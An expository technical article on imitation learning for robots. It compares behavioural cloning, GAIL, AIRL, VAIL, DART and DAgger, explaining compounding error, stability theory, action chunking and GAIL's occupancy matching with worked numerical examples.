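# Imitation learning without stability guarantees: GAIL, AIRL, VAIL, DART and DAgger compared on out-of-sample robustness

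## Behavioural cloning and the states it was never shown

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. An expert supplies records of doing the task, and a learning algorithm turns them into a rule the machine can follow alone. Robot arms and self-driving cars were among its first uses. Imitation learning is useful because many skills are easier to perform than to write down. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

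Researchers call the rule a *policy*. Given a state $s$ (joint angles, say, or a camera image), the policy returns an action $a$ (a motor command, a steering angle), or a probability for each possible action. The *expert* supplies the examples, and the *learner* is the policy in training. The expert can be a person or a program. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained their experts by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score, and gave the learner only recordings of the experts' behaviour. A program can be queried any number of times, so when a method that depends on querying the expert does well in simulation, it may do less well with a human expert.

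A *demonstration* records one run of the expert as a sequence of states and the action the expert took in each. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in the environment, where the policy's own actions determine the next state. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps in the task.

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It treats the problem as regression. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss function that measures how far the model's action is from the expert's, and adjust the model's parameters until the loss is small. For a policy that returns a single action, the loss is typically the squared difference from the expert's action. For one that returns probabilities, it is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is small when the policy $\pi$ assigns high probability to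 the expert's action $a$ in state $s$. The robot does not move during training, and the expert is not needed after the demonstrations are recorded.

Behavioural cloning dates from the late 1980s and is still in use. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe it as the foundation for much later work and note that engineers often use it to produce a reasonable first policy for other methods to refine.

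### A van that only knew the middle of the road

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. It used five hidden units to turn a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction. After training on about five minutes of a person's driving, it could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

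The trouble came from how well the person drove. A good driver keeps to the middle, so every training image shows the road from the middle, paired with the steering that suits that position. When the network steers, its output is slightly off, and after a few seconds the van is half a metre too far to the right. The camera image is now skewed in a way that no training image was. The data contains no example of coming back from the right, so nothing in the regression makes "steer left" the likely output. If the output is "straight on", the van drifts further and the next image is even less like the training images.

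Pomerleau anticipated this problem and added synthetic training examples to address it. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 extra ones, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated the command that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. This works because geometry can be used to calculate both what the camera would have recorded and what the driver should have done. Few robot tasks allow this. For example, a picture of a successful grasp does not show what the hand should have done if the cup had tipped over.

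A quarter-century later, NVIDIA's engineers met the same problem with a much larger network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) states that data from the human driver alone are "not sufficient" and that without examples of recovery the car "will slowly drift off the road". The engineers added cameras on either side of the central one to capture real off-centre views, and again adjusted the images to simulate other shifts and rotations.

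The general name for the mismatch is *covariate shift*: the states the learner meets when it acts differ from the states in its training data. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that this does not happen. A photo classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog has no influence on the next photo, whereas a policy that oversteers changes the next image. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made the point in notation. Write $\ell(s,\pi)$ for how badly the policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in state $s$, and $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_{\pi}$ for the distributions of states that the expert and the learner visit. Cloning looks for the policy that minimises

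$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

whereas the robot's owner wants a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The two expressions differ only in the subscript. When the subscript is $d_\pi$, every change to the policy also changes the states on which it is evaluated, so a fixed dataset cannot represent them.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, turned this into a small piece of bookkeeping. Let $J$ be the learner's disagreement with the expert, summed over a run. Then

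$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner's runs}}[J] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner's runs}}[J] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert's runs}}[J]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert's runs}}[J].$$

The last term is the *on-expert error*, the learner's error on states from the demonstrations, which regression reduces. The difference in brackets is the extra error caused by covariate shift, which regression does not address. An observer sees neither term directly, but can see the *trajectory error*, the distance between the learner's path and the expert's from the same start. When the trajectory error grows over a rollout beyond what the on-expert error suggests, this is called *compounding error*. The next section covers how fast it can grow and when it does not.

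A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that the robot will perform well. Gao and colleagues cite robomimic, a study of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which a low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task. They add that newer policy types, including diffusion models, share this limitation. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) constructs a plasma-control problem and proves that a cloned policy can have arbitrarily small error on the expert's data while the plasma still goes unstable exponentially fast under that policy. The expert's run never excites one particular wave in the plasma, so the data contain nothing about how to damp it. This constructed worst case does not show how often real robots fail this badly, but it does show that fitting the demonstrations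 does not, in general, guarantee that a policy is safe to run.

### Three ways out of the data

An *out-of-sample state* is a state outside the demonstration data. A robot can reach one for different reasons, and a method that addresses one cause may not help with the others.

In the examples so far, the learner's own errors have led it to states it was never shown. The van is off-centre because the policy steered it there. Which states the learner reaches this way depends on the policy and changes with retraining, but we can find them by running the policy and watching.

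New starting states and pushes can put the learner in unfamiliar states even when it has made no mistake. For example, someone may hand over control with two wheels on the verge, or a gust may push the van sideways. Pomerleau described a case of an unfamiliar start. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. The hidden units showed that the network had been steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

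When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has a different result. For example, a given steering angle turns a van less when the road is icy or the van carries a heavy load. The expert's recorded action may then be wrong even in a state that the demonstrations cover perfectly, and more demonstrations with the unloaded van would not help. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) therefore treats arbitrary shifts in the test dynamics as a modified setting, separate from the classic problem of compounding error. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed their method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for changed dynamics.

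These categories overlap a little. A push and a steering error can leave the van in the same spot, and a policy that recovers from there recovers in both cases. But the categories are not interchangeable as tests, because the states a policy reaches through its own errors lie close to the demonstrations, at least at first, while an experimenter can pick a new start as far away as the room allows.

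### What five methods add, and what they cost

Plain cloning asks for nothing except recordings. The methods that this comparison covers all ask for more.

GAIL, AIRL and VAIL all require the learner to practise in the environment. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), by Ho and Ermon, trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. It needs about as much practice as reinforcement learning needed to produce the experts. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), by Fu and colleagues, structures the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it. It needs practice both to learn that reward and to train a new policy on it after the dynamics change. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) derived VAIL (variational adversarial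 imitation learning) from GAIL in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*. VAIL limits the information the discriminator can use, so that it doesn't become too strong for the learner.

The other two methods need more from the expert. DART (disturbances for augmenting robot trajectories), from Laskey and colleagues, adds noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration so that the recordings include recoveries. The expert must be able to do the task despite the noise. DAgger (dataset aggregation), from Ross and colleagues, runs the learner, collects the expert's preferred action for each state it reached, adds these to the data and trains again. This requires an expert on call and, on hardware, a robot that can safely perform badly for a while.

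The five methods unevenly cover the three ways a learner can leave its training data. GAIL, DART and DAgger address the learner's own errors, and AIRL addresses changed dynamics. VAIL's immediate aim is to improve the training process. None of the five was designed primarily for unfamiliar starting states and pushes, although DART's noise is a kind of push.

### Two things called stability

The policy acts, the robot moves, and the new state goes back into the policy. *Closed-loop stability* means that deviations die out as this cycle repeats. *Training stability* means that the learning process settles instead of oscillating or collapsing. Papers often call both just "stability".

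Peng and colleagues write that adversarial training can be "notoriously unstable", by which they mean the training process itself. A discriminator that separates expert from learner almost perfectly gives the learner no useful information about how to improve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise list "stability" among the challenges for GAIL, and attribute the problem to the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's confidence that the behaviour comes from the expert. As $D$ approaches 1, the reward rises sharply, and a tiny change in $D$ can destabilise the policy update. One remedy in their survey is to cap the reward.

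*C-GAIL* (2024) uses control theory to study the stability of GAIL's training. Its differential equations describe how the policy and the discriminator change from one training step to the next. The paper is easy to misread because engineers also use control theory to prove that aircraft and robots settle down. It reports faster convergence, a closer match to the expert's distribution, and smaller swings in the learner's score during training, but does not consider how a robot responds to being pushed.

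Training can converge on a policy whose deviations grow. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested imitation policies for closed-loop stability on three collections of simulated manipulation tasks by perturbing the robot and checking whether the deviation shrank. At one setting of the test, between 3 and 88 moments per task were classified as confidently stable, while hundreds were not. Some of those hundreds were inconclusive, so the results do not show that the policies were unstable nearly everywhere, but they support the paper's conclusion that closed-loop stability is unlikely to emerge reliably from imitation alone.

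### The claim to be tested

*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) proposes a policy whose structure makes all its trajectories converge. Appendix B.3 reviews the alternatives, crediting AIRL with robustness to changed dynamics, VAIL with "training stability", DART with reducing compounding errors, and DAgger-style methods with "some level of safety assurance". It concludes that without stability guarantees these methods "offer no out-of-sample guarantees", and that this limits their use on real robots. The guarantees in question concern closed-loop stability, which is different from the training stability credited to VAIL.

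If a guarantee means a proof that the robot returns to the expert's path, then a method without a proof of stability has, almost by definition, no guarantee out of sample. This is less obvious if other guarantees count. Ross and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on DAgger's expected cost over the states the learner itself visits, some of which may well be out of sample. Abyaneh and colleagues instead define out-of-sample states by perturbations and by starts that differ from the demonstrated ones, and these are the states the five methods target least.

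The appendix makes the empirical claim that the missing guarantee limits use on real robots, but supports it with neither an experiment nor a citation. The improvements that Abyaneh and colleagues report for their own method come from simulated manipulation and navigation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe one of the rival methods more favourably, writing that practice in the environment lets a GAIL learner "recover from deviations". Both descriptions could be right, since a policy may recover most of the time with no proof that it always will. Whether that is good enough depends on the robot and the consequences of a failure.

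## How small errors compound, and when they do not

The oldest estimate of compounding error is based on the number of mistakes the learner makes. Suppose the learner chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right, and picks a different one from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states on the expert's runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes over a run of $T$ steps can then grow with $\varepsilon T^2$, rather than with $\varepsilon T$ as one might expect.

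The derivation is short when both policies are deterministic. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$ of an expert's run, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. As long as the learner agrees with the expert it stays on the expert's path. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that it may be in a state for which it has no data, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. Counting step $t$ itself, $T-t+1$ steps remain, so

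$$\text{cost}(\text{learner}) - \text{cost}(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

In the bound $\varepsilon T^2$, one factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. With 1,000 steps it is 1,000 out of a possible 1,000, so it does not rule out failure at every step.

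The bound is tight in the sense that some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model receives the correct previous item in training, but its own last prediction in use. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps for a model with a 1% training error rate.

The pessimistic assumption is that one mistake ruins the rest of the run. If the expert could recover within a few steps, a mistake may affect only those steps, and DAgger's bound uses this by measuring error on the states the learner visits.

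### A loss function that removes the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that part of the quadratic penalty comes from the choice of loss function and how the analysis counts errors. They studied cloning with the log-loss, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and counted errors by whole run instead of by single step.

The chance that the learner would disagree with a deterministic expert somewhere along an expert's run equals the chance that the learner's own run contains an action the expert would not have taken, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore does not increase the chance of a disagreement. Minimising the log-loss amounts to fitting the probability distribution over entire runs, so with $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, this chance is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$,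 however long the run is. The older analysis gave this bound only for the average disagreement per step, which allows $T$ times as many disagreements over a run of $T$ steps.

The resulting guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{reward}(\text{expert}) - \text{reward}(\text{learner}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The horizon does not appear. If the robot earns a reward only for finishing, $R$ stays fixed and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If it can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly.

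This requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies, which is hard to arrange when the expert is a person. It also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic penalty returns. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the learner may still need on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. They gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. In a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences call for a more complex expert, the shortfall did grow.

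### Why exact agreement fails for continuous actions

Both results depend on how often the learner takes exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for discrete actions such as left, straight and right, but a motor torque is a real number, and an output of 0.7001 counts as a disagreement if the expert's output was 0.7.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with a simple regression problem. The learner sees $n$ noise-free samples of an unknown function with slope at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. It can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, yet in the worst case the expected rate at which its estimate differs at all from the true value is still 1. Putting $\varepsilon = 1$ into the quadratic bound gives $T^2$, which is more than the maximum total loss of a run. The log-loss guarantee fails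 for a similar reason. It requires the learner's distribution over runs to overlap with the expert's, and two deterministic policies that differ only slightly may produce runs with no overlap.

A robot can still perform well when a guarantee fails. In the experiment by Foster and colleagues, the walking figure had continuous actions and a deterministic expert, yet it showed no horizon penalty. These two theorems do not explain that result.

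An obvious repair is to round the actions into bins, as many recent robot models do, so that the learner again chooses from a finite list. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the dynamics are stable and that nearby states lead to similar probabilities over the binned actions. So this repair still needs stability. Without it, as Simchowitz and colleagues point out, the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

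### A worked example

A system with one number as its state is enough to show exponential growth. Let

$$x' = 1.2x + u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $x'$ the next state. With $u=0$ the state grows by 20% per step, much as a pole tips further the more it leans. The expert applies $u=-0.7x$, which gives $x'=0.5x$, so it halves the deviation at each step.

The learner gets one demonstration of 100 steps, starting at $x=0.01$. It fits a policy $u=-kx$ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda k^2$ that favours small gains. The solution is

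$$k = 0.7\,\frac{S}{S+\lambda},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared states in the demonstration. Here $S = 1.33\times10^{-4}$. With $\lambda = 4.9\times10^{-4}$ the learned gain is about 0.15.

This learner fits the demonstration closely. Its largest action error is 0.0055, at the first step, and its mean squared error over the 100 steps is about $4\times10^{-7}$. But when it acts, it multiplies the state by $1.2-0.15=1.05$ at each step. The state is 0.016 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 50 and about 1.3 after 100, which is 130 times further from zero than anything in the data. By then the expert's state would be practically zero. Summed over the run, the squared distance between the learner's path and the expert's is more than 400,000 times the squared action error on the demonstration.

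The learner supplies only about a fifth of the expert's correction. This shortfall barely affects the error because the demonstrated states, and hence the expert's actions, were small. The demonstration is also less informative than its length suggests. The expert halves the state at each step, so the first four steps contribute 99.6% of $S$, and in the other 96 both the state and the expert's actions are close to zero.

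The failure is easy to fix here because any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 makes deviations shrink. If the demonstration had started at 0.02, $S$ would be four times larger, the gain would be about 0.36, and the learner would multiply the state by 0.84 per step. With no penalty, the regression would recover 0.7 exactly. The example shows that a tiny error on the data can accompany a huge error in use, but not that cloning has to fail.

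### Incremental stability

Control theory has a condition that separates systems in which errors fade from systems in which they grow. A system $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ has *exponential incremental input-to-state stability* if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that any two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$ and $u'_t$, satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

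(The prime marks the second run, not the next state.) The term with $x_1-x'_1$ bounds the effect of a different start, which dies out exponentially. The sum bounds the effect of different inputs, which also dies out, so recent differences matter most. If the inputs never differ by more than $e$, those differences change the state by at most $Ce/(1-\rho)$.

A robot that satisfies the condition with no policy attached is *open-loop stable*. We can also apply the condition to the robot and a policy acting together, where the input $u$ is what is added to the policy's action. In the worked example, the expert's loop satisfies the condition with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so a constant action error of $e$ moves the state by at most $2e$. Without the expert, the system does not satisfy the condition for any constants, because deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step.

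A stable expert does not guarantee that cloning is safe. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) treats the learner's loop as the expert's loop plus a disturbance equal to the difference between the two policies' actions. If the expert's loop is stable, a small disturbance should cause a small deviation. But the disturbance depends on the state. In the worked example it is $-0.15x-(-0.7x)=0.55x$, so the learner's loop is $0.5x+0.55x$. The disturbance grows as the state drifts, so no fixed bound on it applies.

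Tu and colleagues avoided this by allowing only learners whose closed loops are stable. When the expert's closed loop contracts, meaning that all its trajectories converge exponentially to one another, the number of demonstrations the learner needs does not depend on the horizon. However, they assume that the dynamics are known. If they are not, it is unclear how to check that a candidate policy will be stable on the real robot.

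### What expert data alone cannot settle

Simchowitz and colleagues studied imitation learning when the learner has only demonstrations and does not know the dynamics. They began with conditions that look very favourable, in which the system is stable without a policy and under the expert's policy, and both the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic.

Their main theorem concerns *simple* policies. A policy is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. A smooth neural network with fixed Gaussian noise qualifies. The theorem describes a family of tasks on which cloning can reach an on-expert error of order $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a task on which the extra cost in use is at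 least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower for policies that can bend more sharply.

If the system is unstable without a policy, the factor becomes $2^T$, up to a constant ceiling, and the result is no longer restricted to simple policies. A learner that uses memory, randomness or abrupt changes of action still fails on some task. This theorem requires a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps. The system in the worked example is unstable but has only one dimension, so the theorem does not cover it.

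These worst-case results show that each algorithm does badly on at least one task in the family, but they don't show how common such tasks are in robotics. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that their stable tasks are not unusual, and the core of the proof does use very ordinary systems.

#### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one action for each coordinate. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.2, the first coordinate evolves as follows:

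| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x_1$ | $1.2x_1+0.3x_2+u_1$ | $-0.95x_1+0.3x_2+u_1$ |
| Expert's $u_1$ | $-1.2x_1-0.3x_2$ | $0.95x_1-0.3x_2$ |

Both systems are stable without a policy. A is stable because its second coordinate reacts to $x_1$ and pulls it back. Each expert also stabilises its own system.

Suppose these demonstrations all start with $x_1=0$. Experts A and B both keep $x_1$ at zero, so their recordings are identical. The recordings show that the correct response to $x_2$ is $-0.3x_2$, but they contain no information about the correct response to $x_1$.

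A learner that copies the response to $x_2$ cancels the link that kept system A stable. If it responds to the first coordinate with $a x_1$, then $x_1$ is multiplied at each step by $1.2+a$ in system A and by $-0.95+a$ in system B. Deviations shrink in both systems only if both multipliers lie between $-1$ and $1$. That interval is 2 wide and the multipliers are 2.15 apart, so the learner is unstable in at least one system for every choice of $a$. The best compromise, $a=-0.125$, still makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step.

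A learner that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would fail to imitate the expert on the demonstrations. To produce the small initial deviation in $x_1$, the construction adds a separate region where half of the runs start and the expert follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. The estimation error pushes $x_1$ slightly away from zero at the first step, and the instability then makes this deviation grow.

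When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system, the policies' error when run on the system rose during training, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any learned policy, because the system settles by itself. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess, did better than plain cloning.

More complex policies can sometimes keep errors from compounding. For example, a one-dimensional system may multiply the state by either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$, with $\rho>1$, when the learner does not know which sign applies. A policy that alternates between adding $\rho x$ and subtracting it will apply the right correction within two steps and bring the state to zero. No smooth policy that depends only on the current state can do this.

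#### Which methods the theorems cover

The theorems cover every algorithm that learns from expert demonstrations alone. This includes *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then searches for a policy that maximizes it, but only if the algorithm has no further interaction with the environment. GAIL, AIRL and VAIL interact with the environment during training, so the theorems do not apply to them as normally used. Nor do they apply to DAgger, which queries the expert about new states, or to DART, which changes the demonstrations themselves.

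This matters for Abyaneh and colleagues' claim that methods without stability guarantees are limited on real robots. The lower bounds are strong evidence that cloning from ordinary demonstrations can go badly wrong, even when the expert is stable. They are not evidence against the five methods, because each has access to something the theorems rule out. But falling outside the theorems does not give a method any guarantee either. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open what practice in the environment can and cannot achieve.

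#### Demonstrations that cover more states

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning with a smooth policy works under certain conditions. The result assumes that the system is stable under the expert's control and that, at each step after the start, the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region of the state space instead of lying on a thin line. Once the policy's error on the expert's states is small enough, the bound on its error when deployed grows only linearly with the horizon. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert.

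The pair of systems above violates this condition because every demonstration has $x_1=0$ once it enters that region. Data with varied $x_1$ would show how the expert responds to it, which is enough to tell A from B. Good experts, like ALVINN's driver, seldom produce such data on their own. One way to get it is to add noise to the expert's commands. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this prevents exponential growth in error when the expert's closed loop is stable and everything is smooth.

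### Action chunking

Many recent robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions at once and execute several of them before observing the state again. Ignoring feedback while a chunk is running can limit compounding errors, because feedback drove the growth in the examples above. There the learner reacted wrongly to its own deviation and made it larger, which led to a larger wrong reaction at the next step.

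Zhang and colleagues proved that action chunking can stop errors from compounding if the system is open-loop stable. They assume that each chunk is a sequence of actions that some stable policy would take in some model of the system, which need not resemble the real one. With long enough chunks, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on expert trajectories, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so short chunks may be enough.

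When a system is stable on its own, executing several actions without new feedback can keep a learner's errors from compounding. Suppose the system is $x'=0.8x+u$, which settles to zero when $u=0$, and a badly trained learner applies $u=0.25x$. If the learner acts on fresh feedback at every step, it multiplies the state by 1.05 each time, as in the worked example. Suppose instead that it plans ten actions from the current state, starting with $0.25x$ and halving each time, and executes them all without new feedback. The state at the end of the chunk is about $0.2x$ because the system's tendency to settle outweighs the learner's mistake, so the next chunk starts from a smaller deviation.

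Chunking makes errors grow faster in the unstable system $x'=1.2x+u$. Suppose the same ridge regression predicts the expert's next ten actions, each again at about a fifth of the right size. After one chunk of ten steps the state has grown by a factor of 4.9, compared with 1.6 when the learner acts on feedback at every step. After 100 steps the state is about 75,000 instead of 1.3. Even a learner with the right gain couldn't respond to a push until the end of the chunk, and the effect of the push would grow by 20% per step in the meantime.

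The experiments by Zhang and colleagues follow this pattern. On a difficult simulated task, in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting more actions without executing them had much less effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking made performance far worse.

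Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the *low-level controller*, the fast feedback loop that makes a robot's joints or hand follow commanded positions. If the policy outputs positions for the hand, this controller keeps correcting the motion while the chunk runs, so the system the policy controls is already stable. The controller's gains, which set how strongly it corrects, may also matter. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the gains of such a controller affect the growth of a cloned policy's prediction errors.

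Direct measurements cast some doubt on whether this is the full explanation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* describes tests that added a small error to one action, then replayed the rest of the recorded actions without feedback. On three simulated arm tasks, the median growth rates imply that the deviation grows by roughly 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Most of the measurements were again inconclusive, and growth was usually concentrated in the first few steps, so short tests can exaggerate it. Still, among the states with a clear result, growth was more common than decay. The theorem assumes a single rate of decay that holds everywhere, but an arm touching an object may behave quite differently from one moving freely.

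Chunking may therefore also help for other reasons. It reduces the number of decisions per run and can reproduce pauses and other habits of the demonstrator that depend on more than the current state. Frequent feedback was not a reliable alternative. Even when a policy received the current state after every step, a growing error rarely became one that clearly shrank. The paper recommends explicitly training policies on deviations they must recover from.

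## GAIL: learning to visit the same states as the expert

A learner that practises during training can reach the states that its own mistakes lead to before it is deployed. Ho and Ermon designed GAIL for a learner that can practise without limit but cannot query the expert and receives no reward for the task.

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The policy is trained to maximize total reward over a run, so training discourages actions that lead to trouble later. Many of these algorithms are slow because they solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy this procedure ends with, and then found a more direct way to reach it.

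### Matching occupancy measures

Their answer depends on the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later visits count less. The sum of $\rho_\pi$ over all state-action pairs is $1/(1-\gamma)$, an effective horizon of 100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$.

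In the worked example from the last section, the expert spends 96 of its 100 steps within 0.001 of zero, while the cloned learner spends more than half of its steps further than 0.1 from zero. The two policies choose almost the same actions on the expert's states, yet their occupancy measures overlap very little.

Not every table of visit counts belongs to a policy. Visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other states:

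$$\sum_a\rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes the dynamics. Any $\rho$ that satisfies this equation comes from exactly one policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) followed by reinforcement learning (RL) returns the policy

$$\mathrm{RL}\circ\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}).$$

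The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are. The penalty $\psi$ keeps the cost function from overfitting, and its convex conjugate $\psi^*$ penalizes the difference between the two occupancy measures. Learning a cost and then training a policy on it therefore amounts to looking for a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, equally often. The cost rises wherever the learner goes more often than the expert, which leads the learner to go there less.

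If $\psi$ is constant, the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly. This is useless in a large environment, because a few recordings contain almost none of the state-action pairs the expert might visit, and an exact match would rule out any pair that wasn't recorded. Older methods avoided this problem by building the cost from a few hand-picked features, but a learner can match the expert on every feature and still behave differently. GAIL uses a $\psi$ that allows any negative cost function and adapts to the expert's data.

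### One round of training

With that choice of $\psi$, the penalty measures how well the best possible classifier can tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's confidence, between 0 and 1, that a pair comes from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the opposite probability, which changes only the labels.) GAIL then solves

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

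where $\lambda$ sets the weight on randomness. With the best discriminator and $\lambda=0$, the expression equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. That divergence is zero only when they are identical.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs in the environment and the algorithm records the states and actions, 50,000 pairs per round in the harder tasks.
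2. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling these pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Each of the learner's pairs receives the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.
4. For each action, the algorithm estimates the discounted reward over the rest of the run, and makes actions with high totals more likely. The update rule, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limits how far the policy can move in one round.

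The best discriminator is $D=\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$, so the reward it produces is $\log(1+\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$. This reward is zero for a state-action pair that only the learner visits and large for one that the expert visits much more often than the learner.

### Why practice counters compounding error

GAIL trains on the states the learner drifts into, and the discriminator learns to mark them as unlike the expert's. Because step 4 adds up later rewards, an action that looks harmless but leads off course ten steps later gets a low total, while one that brings the learner back gets a high total even if no demonstration contains the state it started from. In this way, a driving policy could learn to steer a van left when it is half a metre off-centre, without a demonstration of that correction.

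In the worked example, suppose a crude discriminator checks only whether the state lies within 0.01 of zero. All 100 of the expert's states do, but the cloned learner starts at 0.01 and drifts to about 1.3, so only its first state does. Ignoring discounting, the best such discriminator outputs 100/101 inside the range and 0 outside, which gives a reward of 4.6 inside and zero outside. A policy that stays inside collects far more reward than the cloned learner, so training favours stronger corrections. The reward is zero at any distance outside the range, whereas a neural-network discriminator would give smoother scores that also reward partial improvement.

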